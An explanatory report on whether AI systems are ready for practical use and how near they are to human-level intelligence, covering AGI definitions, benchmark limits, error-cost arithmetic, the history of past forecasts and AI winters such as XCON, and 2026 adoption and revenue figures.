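# Is AI ready for practical use, and how fast is it approaching human-level intelligence?

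## What "ready for use" and "human-level" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work people do by thinking, such as reading, calculating, planning and writing. The modern field dates from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and matching human intelligence has been among its goals from the start. People outside the field mostly want to know whether they can rely on AI systems for real work, how far those systems are from human ability, and how quickly they are approaching it.

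Two results from late 2026 seem to conflict but are compatible, and explaining why requires defining some terms. In September, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives OpenAI's account that one of its internal models generated the proof and a second model checked it. In November, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

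### The systems and how people test them

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which are programs trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word. Musser's September 2026 article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers this a special skill. In his view, good predictions depend on both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so a model that has mastered language can work on almost anything people can put into words.

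A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. The first appeared in September 2024. The extra work can improve the answer, but it takes time and money. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on one widely watched index of tests in November 2026, but needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. More than four minutes passed before the first word of an answer appeared, which is fine for a job that can run overnight but far too slow for a telephone helpline.

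An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and is allowed to take many steps towards a goal by itself. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work as an agent to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, install and test software, and troubleshoot on-screen problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

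OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all score near the top, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why a high score is weaker evidence about real work than it looks. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty to separate new AI systems from old ones, not to measure them against humans. They also tend to pick tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what professionals do. And developers sometimes train a model for a specific benchmark, as a school might drill pupils for one exam.

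A model's benchmark score also depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society. A buyer who uses different tools or settings may therefore get quite different results.

### When a system is ready for a job

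Whether an AI system is ready for use depends on the job. Four things matter: how often the system makes mistakes, how much damage a mistake does, how much work it takes to check the output, and how the total cost compares with paying a person to do the work.

The four fit into one line of arithmetic. Suppose a run of the AI costs C and a check of its output costs K. The AI gets a share p of tasks wrong, the checker catches a share d of those errors, a caught error costs R to put right, and a missed one does damage L. The average cost per task is then

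C + K + p × [d × R + (1 − d) × L]

A person who charges H per task and makes an uncaught mistake on a share q of tasks costs an average of H + q × L per task, where L is the loss from an uncaught mistake. The AI is ready for the job when its average cost is lower, it works fast enough, and the law allows its use.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a person needs two hours per task at $60 an hour, or $120, and gets 2% of tasks wrong. An AI run costs $27, about what Fable 5.2 cost per benchmark task, and the AI gets 10% wrong. A 20-minute check of each AI result costs $20 and catches half of the errors, and a person then redoes those tasks at $120 each. If a missed error does $500 of damage, the AI costs $78 per task on average and the person $130. If it does $10,000 of damage, the AI costs $553 and the person $320. The same AI is cheaper than the person only when a missed error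 does less than about $2,230 of damage.

More checking can make the AI the cheaper option again. If an error still costs $10,000 but the checker spends a full hour and catches nine errors in ten, the AI's cost falls to $198, well under the person's $320. So a claim that AI is ready for some job means little without an error rate, a price and an amount of human checking. A system with five times a person's error rate can be worth using, and one that errs less often than a person may not be if each run is expensive enough. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which reports results on a benchmark of high-value work, notes that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2.

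When people judge whether AI is ready for use, they most easily forget the effort of checking its output. Sometimes this takes almost no effort, because a computer can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, however the model found it. Sometimes it takes as long as doing the work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, falls between these extremes. Its prose came mostly from language models, and the drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. The team went through dozens of rounds of correction, and at the end each of the four coauthors separately checked every reference. They still judged that the method let a small team produce a more thorough synthesis more quickly. The models were ready for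 this use despite a large K, in a field where a false citation is embarrassing but seldom dangerous.

Whether AI is "human-level" also depends on which tools the person it is compared with can use. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, point out that comparing a self-driving car with a human driver who lacks all modern safety aids would not be very informative, since the realistic alternative is a driver who has some of them. Similarly, the alternative to an AI agent for office work in 2026 is usually an employee who uses a language model.

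### How small errors add up

An agent's job may take hundreds of steps, so even a low error rate per step can make most jobs fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that a job of n steps succeeds is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100 steps, and it first drops below one half at 69 steps.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
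|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If its error rate per step falls to a tenth, an agent can finish jobs about ten times as long with the same odds of success.

Real agents often do better than this calculation predicts, because a mistake causes failure only if it goes uncorrected. A programming agent can run its code, see the error message and try again. If an agent corrects half of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the success rate rises to 90%.

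How well an AI agent can recover from mistakes depends on the job. Software gives quick and fairly reliable feedback, since a program with a mistake may not run. Mistakes in a market analysis are easier to miss, because one built on the wrong year's figures reads as smoothly as a correct one. Some steps, such as sending an email or making a payment, also cannot be undone, so the agent can fix mistakes only beforehand.

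The assumption that steps succeed or fail independently is also shaky, and the real completion rate can be higher or lower than it predicts. Two agents could each get 99% of steps right on 100-step jobs and still finish very different numbers of them. An agent that misreads the instructions on one job in a hundred, gets every step of that job wrong, and does the rest perfectly would finish 99% of its jobs. An agent that makes one uncorrected error in every job would finish none. Tests that score whole tasks are therefore more useful than per-step accuracy alone.

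### What "human-level" could mean

Readiness is judged one job at a time, while human-level intelligence means matching people's performance across almost the whole range of cognitive tasks. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Morris and colleagues trace to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. They also note that this loose definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people to use for the comparison.

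The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends only on a system's results, which makes it testable in principle. But it does not specify what "most" means, or whether the comparison is with a typical worker or an excellent one. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new OpenAI principles with less about AGI and more about the present.

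Forecasters need a definition precise enough for a panel to judge later whether it has been met. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the much tighter definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, someone better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The human standard is that of 2025, so the target does not rise as professionals get better with AI help.

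The word "every" makes this a strict test, because a system that falls short in a single occupation fails. The cost clause is generous, though. A system that did excellent work in every occupation at four times a person's wage would count as AGI here, but would still fail the fourth condition of readiness in most offices. Conversely, a cheap, narrow system may be ready for its one job without being close to general.

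*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, by adapting the kinds of test psychologists give to people. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 is AGI.

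By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience and retain what was learned. Researchers call such a profile uneven, or "jagged", because it is far above most people in some areas and far below them in others. The choice to weight all abilities equally matters, because a system with no lasting memory can't score above 90%, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also say explicitly that they measure human-level ability and do not predict automation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, takes a similar approach, with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

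Morris and colleagues doubt that a single threshold for human-level AI is useful. They grade systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI". "Emerging" is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" is better than everyone. Generality is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman and narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT was general but only "Emerging", because it reached the competent level on a few tasks, such as short essays, and fell below it on most. A general system's grade depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise it. A system only has to demonstrate its ability to earn a grade, and does not have to be in use.

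This scheme is useful partly because other people's definitions can be placed on it. Its creators put the definition in OpenAI's charter at about the "Exceptional" level and several older academic definitions at "Competent". Its weakness is the generality scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality, like performance, comes in degrees, and they propose five levels of it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

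| Definition | Whom the AI must match | Which tasks count | How many of them | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | "Humans", not specified | Economically valuable work | "Most" | No condition on cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | A 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90% in each occupation | On sale, at no more than five times human cost |
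| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | All | No condition |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Most | No condition |

The same system can meet one definition and fail another. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is at least an "Emerging AGI", since the much weaker ChatGPT of 2023 already had that grade. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig would call it AGI without the qualifier, since they argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because the term means generality. The model clearly fails the forecasting panel's definition. Research at Epoch AI is a non-physical occupation, and GPT-6.2 Astra was among the models that did not match an ordinary employee there, let alone the best tenth of the profession.

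### The complaint that the term is empty

Some critics conclude that AGI is a slogan. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, write that the term "famously lacks a precise meaning" and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Two examples support their criticism. Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to the ability to generate $100 billion in profit, which is precise but measures commercial success rather than intelligence. Hanna and Bender argue that the vagueness helps companies attract investment and public money without having to describe the technology.

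Other sources describe the same disagreement over what AGI means, with less suspicion. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions ranging from passing three of five set challenges to outperforming "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. The AGI Society, which promotes the subject, acknowledges that no test of AGI is generally accepted and notes that the industry leaders who announced AGI's arrival in September 2026 did not define it.

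The complaint is right about the word and much of the publicity, but it applies less to the better definitions, which are specific enough for a model to fail. Anyone can check whether a model stores new memories, or whether it outperforms good accountants at nine-tenths of an accountant's tasks, and the answer may well be no. Forecasts still depend heavily on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast differed by 69 years depending on whether they were asked about machines that can do every task or about the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also find that people who share a definition, a workplace and the same data often still disagree about when AGI will come, so clearer definitions would settle only part of the argument.

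### Ability, reliability, use and speed

Much of the remaining confusion comes from failing to distinguish what a system can do, how reliably it does it, how widely people use it, and how fast each of these is changing.

A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts has the ability to solve it. Its reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, and how much reliability a job needs depends on the costs set out above. This distinction largely explains the contrast between the Navier–Stokes proof and Epoch's tasks. In mathematics, one good attempt is enough because a computer can pick it out and the failures do no harm. Research reports have no such automatic check, so somebody competent has to read each one, and reading forty-nine bad reports is expensive.

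An AI system can also perform below its full ability when ordinary people use it. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as "Expert" for the quality of its pictures, but thought it was perhaps only "Competent" in practice because most users could not write prompts that produced its best results.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is part of widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. Wide use does not prove that a tool is reliable, since people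 will use an unreliable one where mistakes do little harm. Little use may be due to law, habit or price rather than unreliability.

Measures also improve at different speeds, for the same reasons, so the rate of progress on one does not carry over to another. Hong and colleagues note that AI systems keep saturating new benchmarks while their economic impact seems to grow more slowly. The reverse can also happen, because errors compound over long tasks. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, the four-point gain might look slow, but its chance of completing a 100-step job with no repairs rises from 0.6% to 37%.

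## Past claims that AI was ready, and past forecasts

Since the 1950s, people have repeatedly claimed that AI was about to become useful or that human-level intelligence was near. The boldest forecasts of human-level intelligence came before 1973, while companies made their loudest claims of readiness in the 1980s. Disappointment followed both times, and many people now cite this record as a reason to doubt the current boom, though plenty of sceptics have also been wrong.

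### The early forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years", of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The forecast is a little milder in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But it was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

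Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely travel down a straight corridor as fit to explore the moon.

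In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, 16 years away. In 1970, he guessed a later date for an "ultraintelligent machine", about 1994, which was 24 years away.

Researchers as a whole were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly expected it to take more than 50 years.

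### The Lighthill report and the first cuts

The first large cut in AI funding was to machine translation. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English, and the press coverage was enthusiastic. The demonstration used 49 selected sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1966, a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government stopped funding it.

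Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report found that no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step must examine 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and 100 billion billion to look twenty ahead. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones. John McCarthy, a leading American researcher, replied correctly that researchers had known about this from the beginning, but his reply did not solve the problem. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

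American funding was also shrinking. A 1969 law required the Defense Department's research agency to fund work with a direct military purpose, and by 1974 AI projects were struggling to find support. People later called such periods "AI winters".

The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of the main American interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* places the real winter in the late 1980s. Funding may still have been cut while the field grew, since membership measures interest rather than money.

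### XCON and the expert-systems boom

Expert systems were partly an answer to the combinatorial explosion. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists, so they can often find the right step without searching through alternatives. The best-known commercial one was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

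DEC let customers choose their own parts, and a typical computer had about 90. Some orders lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. XCON completed each order and drew diagrams showing where everything went. It followed if–then rules. For example, if it was placing a certain kind of circuit board and had found enough free slots of the right type, it checked for panel space next.

In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott describes how a program's performance in a trial differed from its performance at work. The prototype had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Special cases required another 500 rules. In late 1979, six experts checked the program's output on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected the program would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40%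 of orders.

Around a fifth of those reports were false alarms, and another fifth came from errors in the data people had typed in. The rest, affecting roughly a quarter of orders, came from faults in XCON or its parts database. McDermott's explanation was that the program had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its knowledge was still very incomplete.

DEC could use XCON anyway because a technical editor checked the diagrams before anyone built the machine. The program also improved, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook's estimate that it was saving DEC $40 million a year by then. Other estimates are $25 million a year and $40 million over six years. Even the lowest is more than $6 million a year, for a program whose first in-house team had 12 people, so XCON was ready for its job.

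XCON's weakness was that it was hard to maintain. It could not learn, so whenever DEC changed its products or an unusual order exposed a gap, someone had to work out what was missing and write a rule. Adding rules one at a time also made them redundant and hard to follow. In 1980 McDermott's team spent four person-months rewriting the program and cut it from 750 rules to 500, but it had grown to 850 by December and later reached 2,500.

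Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The first team assigned to maintain XCON, DEC's expert system, did not know the language it was written in and needed about a year and much help from the university to take over. DEC eventually set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. By the early 1990s, XCON had become too expensive to maintain.

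Other companies had copied the idea. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That total included robots, vision systems and special hardware. The expert-systems business itself never grew very large, an industry analyst of the time recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories*. Expectations were much higher. In 1984 the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth forecast that AI would soon replace lawyers, doctors and financial experts, according to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* (2020). When an interviewer asked him about the forecast in 1998, Hayes-Roth laughed and said the interviewer had a mean streak.

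Some researchers predicted the crash. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) warned of an "AI Winter". Roger Schank, also of Yale, pointed out that big companies were filling AI groups with people who had little training in AI. He thought the companies would be disappointed and would complain to the government officials who paid for research.

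Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. By 1987, ordinary workstations had become good enough to replace these machines, and a hardware industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. The American defence research agency also cut its AI spending. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised computers that could converse and translate, ended in 1992 without meeting those goals.

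### What reviews of old forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. About a third gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. This pattern is suspicious because a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work sound important, but is too distant to be proven wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, and found no support for it.

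Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared as both expert and non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. In Armstrong's corrected count, 54% of the dates predicted by researchers working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those predicted by other AI researchers.

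AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned-up version of the same collection, with 65 predictions. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. Dates in public statements also tended to be about a decade earlier than those similar people gave in surveys. People with exciting views are probably more likely to publish them, so a collection of famous quotations will make a field's views look more exciting than they are.

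By 2012, 15 forecasts in the collection had failed and none had succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed counts as a failure. The median date in the collection was 2030, which is still to come.

Armstrong and Sotala have a good argument for wide uncertainty. People can often estimate how long a project will take if it needs only labour and money, but nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. If human-level AI depends on insights, it could likewise come much later or much sooner than forecasters expect.

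### When sceptics were wrong

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' forecasts for particular tasks with what happened, and finds that AI did some tasks earlier than forecast and others later. The experts expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had not done so when the comparison was made.

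Language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence. Researchers surveyed by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues in 2023 gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey.

Sceptical articles from these years are useful because they named things AI could not do. Business Standard's 2017 column *Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer* called AI systems "one-trick ponies" and cited a report that reading Chinese, understanding spoken Chinese and recommending Chinese restaurants would each need a very different system. By 2024 a single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do all three.

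*Artificial intelligence isn't very intelligent and won't be any time soon* (Velez-Ginorio, 2019) used the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example of missing common sense. The game-playing programs lacked the knowledge, which children have, that keys open doors. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark score on that game in 2020, though only after far more practice than a child needs. The article also repeated the finding about experts and non-experts, three years after Grace had corrected it.

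A scientist writing in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* (2022) made several claims that are easy to check:

- GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, struggled with basic arithmetic. Four years later, OpenAI's models were producing proofs in research mathematics.
- Image generators asked for a horse riding an astronaut drew an astronaut riding a horse. The blogger Scott Alexander bet that year that they would learn to combine objects correctly by 2025, and announced victory in July 2025 with pictures from GPT-4o.
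- Companies had promised driverless cars and never delivered them. The cars were late, but they now carry paying passengers in several American cities.
- AI was unreliable and coped badly with unusual circumstances. This complaint has lasted best. The failure of the newest models to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own staff is one recent example.
- Human-level AI was "likely decades away". Nobody can score this yet.

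The sceptics described existing systems fairly accurately, but they wrongly assumed that the next systems would fail in the same ways. Developers can use a published list of failures to decide what to work on. Muehlhauser finds a similar problem in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, which was largely right about the methods of the time. Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, when his argument applied only to computers programmed with those methods.

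### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works, which is known as the AI effect. Phillips (1999) titled a thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s *If It Works, It's Not AI*. The effect was already visible during the boom. Schank told the 1984 panel that when he described some new educational software to a colleague and said it contained no AI, the colleague asked if it was "sort of like expert systems".

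The effect makes AI look less ready than it is. Suppose researchers develop ten techniques and six become ordinary products, such as route planners and spam filters. If people no longer count those six as AI, they see only four techniques that do not work yet and conclude that AI never delivers. In the early 2000s some researchers made this worse by giving their work other names, because "artificial intelligence" had a bad reputation with funders. In the 2020s sellers have the opposite commercial incentive, and they label very ordinary software as AI.

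People can still reasonably change their minds about what counts as intelligence. Some early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would capture the core of human thought. Deep Blue showed otherwise, because it played great chess but could do nothing else. A chess program is therefore a fair example of AI that works, but poor evidence that human-level intelligence is near.

### Whether past hype means present hype

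The argument that AI must be hype now because it was hype before rests on about three cases: machine translation, the early search for general intelligence, and expert systems. That is a small sample, and today's systems differ from all three in important ways.

One difference is that language models are more general than XCON. XCON's rules covered only DEC's computers, and even a new model of computer required new rules. The same language model can fill in forms, write software and answer questions about law without anyone writing rules for each job. This removes much of the burdensome upkeep that XCON required. However, McDermott could usually correct a mistake in XCON by adding or changing a rule, and a language model has no such rules to edit.

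Customers are also spending far more. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, while the whole AI industry of 1988 took in a few billion. Revenue shows that people want the product, but not that selling it is profitable. *The Next Web* reported in November that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion.

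Researchers can now measure AI progress across many tasks and many years. In the 1960s, forecasters relied mostly on a few impressive programs and their own intuition. A measured trend can still mislead if the tests differ from real work, but other people can check it.

People still mistake demonstrations for finished products. The 49 Russian sentences of 1954 and XCON's 50 trial orders both made a system look closer to dependable use than it was, and a high benchmark score can do the same today. The 2022 Scientific American article called this "demoware", a term from the software industry.

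A financial crash would not settle the question either. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the current one and notes that busts damage research funding as well as commercial investment, so a crash could slow progress. But the makers of Lisp computers failed because cheaper machines could run the same programs, and DEC was still using XCON to configure orders when those companies failed.

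## What deployed systems show

People already use AI and pay for it, which is the most direct evidence that it is ready for practical use. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, the two largest sellers of language models together take in roughly $100 billion a year, and driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities. But lawyers have also cited court cases that AI made up, companies have paid for AI projects that earned nothing, and nine in ten executives see no effect from AI on their firm's productivity.

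### Use by firms

The best official figures on AI use by businesses come from the US Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The businesses take turns, so each one answers every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began to ask about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers small jobs such as drafting emails.

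In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses answered yes to the Census Bureau's old question about AI use in September 2023, and about 10% did in late 2025. The new question immediately raised the figure to about 18%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the figure then rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with no change in wording. The next figures will be harder to compare, because an executive order has made the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI.

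Short-term movements in these figures can mislead. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show use by large companies falling, from about 14% to 12%. Willison repeated the exercise a year later and found that, on the broader question, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Use among firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21% and 24%. Use also varies widely by industry. In May 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, but only about 14% of retailers did, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

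Other surveys report much higher use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census figure with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives.

| Survey | Who is in the sample | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
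| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | Businesses of all sizes across the US | Any business function in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

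Most of the gap probably comes from who is in the sample. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, while most businesses in the Census survey's population are small. Ramp's customers are not typical either, so the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates Ramp's result by describing it as more than half of "all businesses". The Census figure is the best estimate of how many firms use AI. To estimate the share of the economy that does, it makes more sense to weight each firm by its number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses Census data from the winter of 2025–26, finds that this raises the rate from 18% to 32%.

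These numbers don't measure how much a firm depends on AI. A company where one person in marketing uses a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around agents, and the first kind seems more common. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer.

### Use by individuals

Individuals took up AI faster than their employers did, or at least faster than employers reported. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that about 41% of people in one survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, when only 18% of firms reported using AI. Part of this gap arises because large firms employ many people but each count as one firm. Some employees also use chatbots without telling their employers.

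In polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos, the share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). Most use in March was still light. Among people who had used AI in the past week, 62% said they did one or two quick tasks on the day they used it most, and 6% said they used it heavily all day (Ipsos, 2026).

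The level of daily use is less certain than its direction. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts it at 24% in February 2026, three times what Epoch AI and Ipsos found a month later. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Ipsos asked on how many days they had used an AI service in the last week. People may say they use chatbots daily even if they skip many days. For weekly use, SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) reports a rise from 52% to 65% of adults by May. The trend is best followed within one survey, but even a single survey can change its answer options. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) reports that the top option became "5 or more days" in October, so the new results cannot simply be added to the old series.

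In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 American employees, half used AI at work but only 13% used it every day (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*).

AI companies can count use directly instead of asking people to remember it. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI staff and outside economists counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, about 26 per user. Around 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. These counts are more exact than a survey, but they cover only one company's product, and the company chooses what to publish.

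Use is also only indirect evidence of benefit. Someone who uses a tool every day and can judge its answers probably benefits from it, but a company that buys subscriptions for all its staff because its competitors did may not.

### Revenue and prices

In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion (Stewart, 2026). Six leading Chinese AI companies together had about $11 billion. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds the revenue received over the past twelve months.

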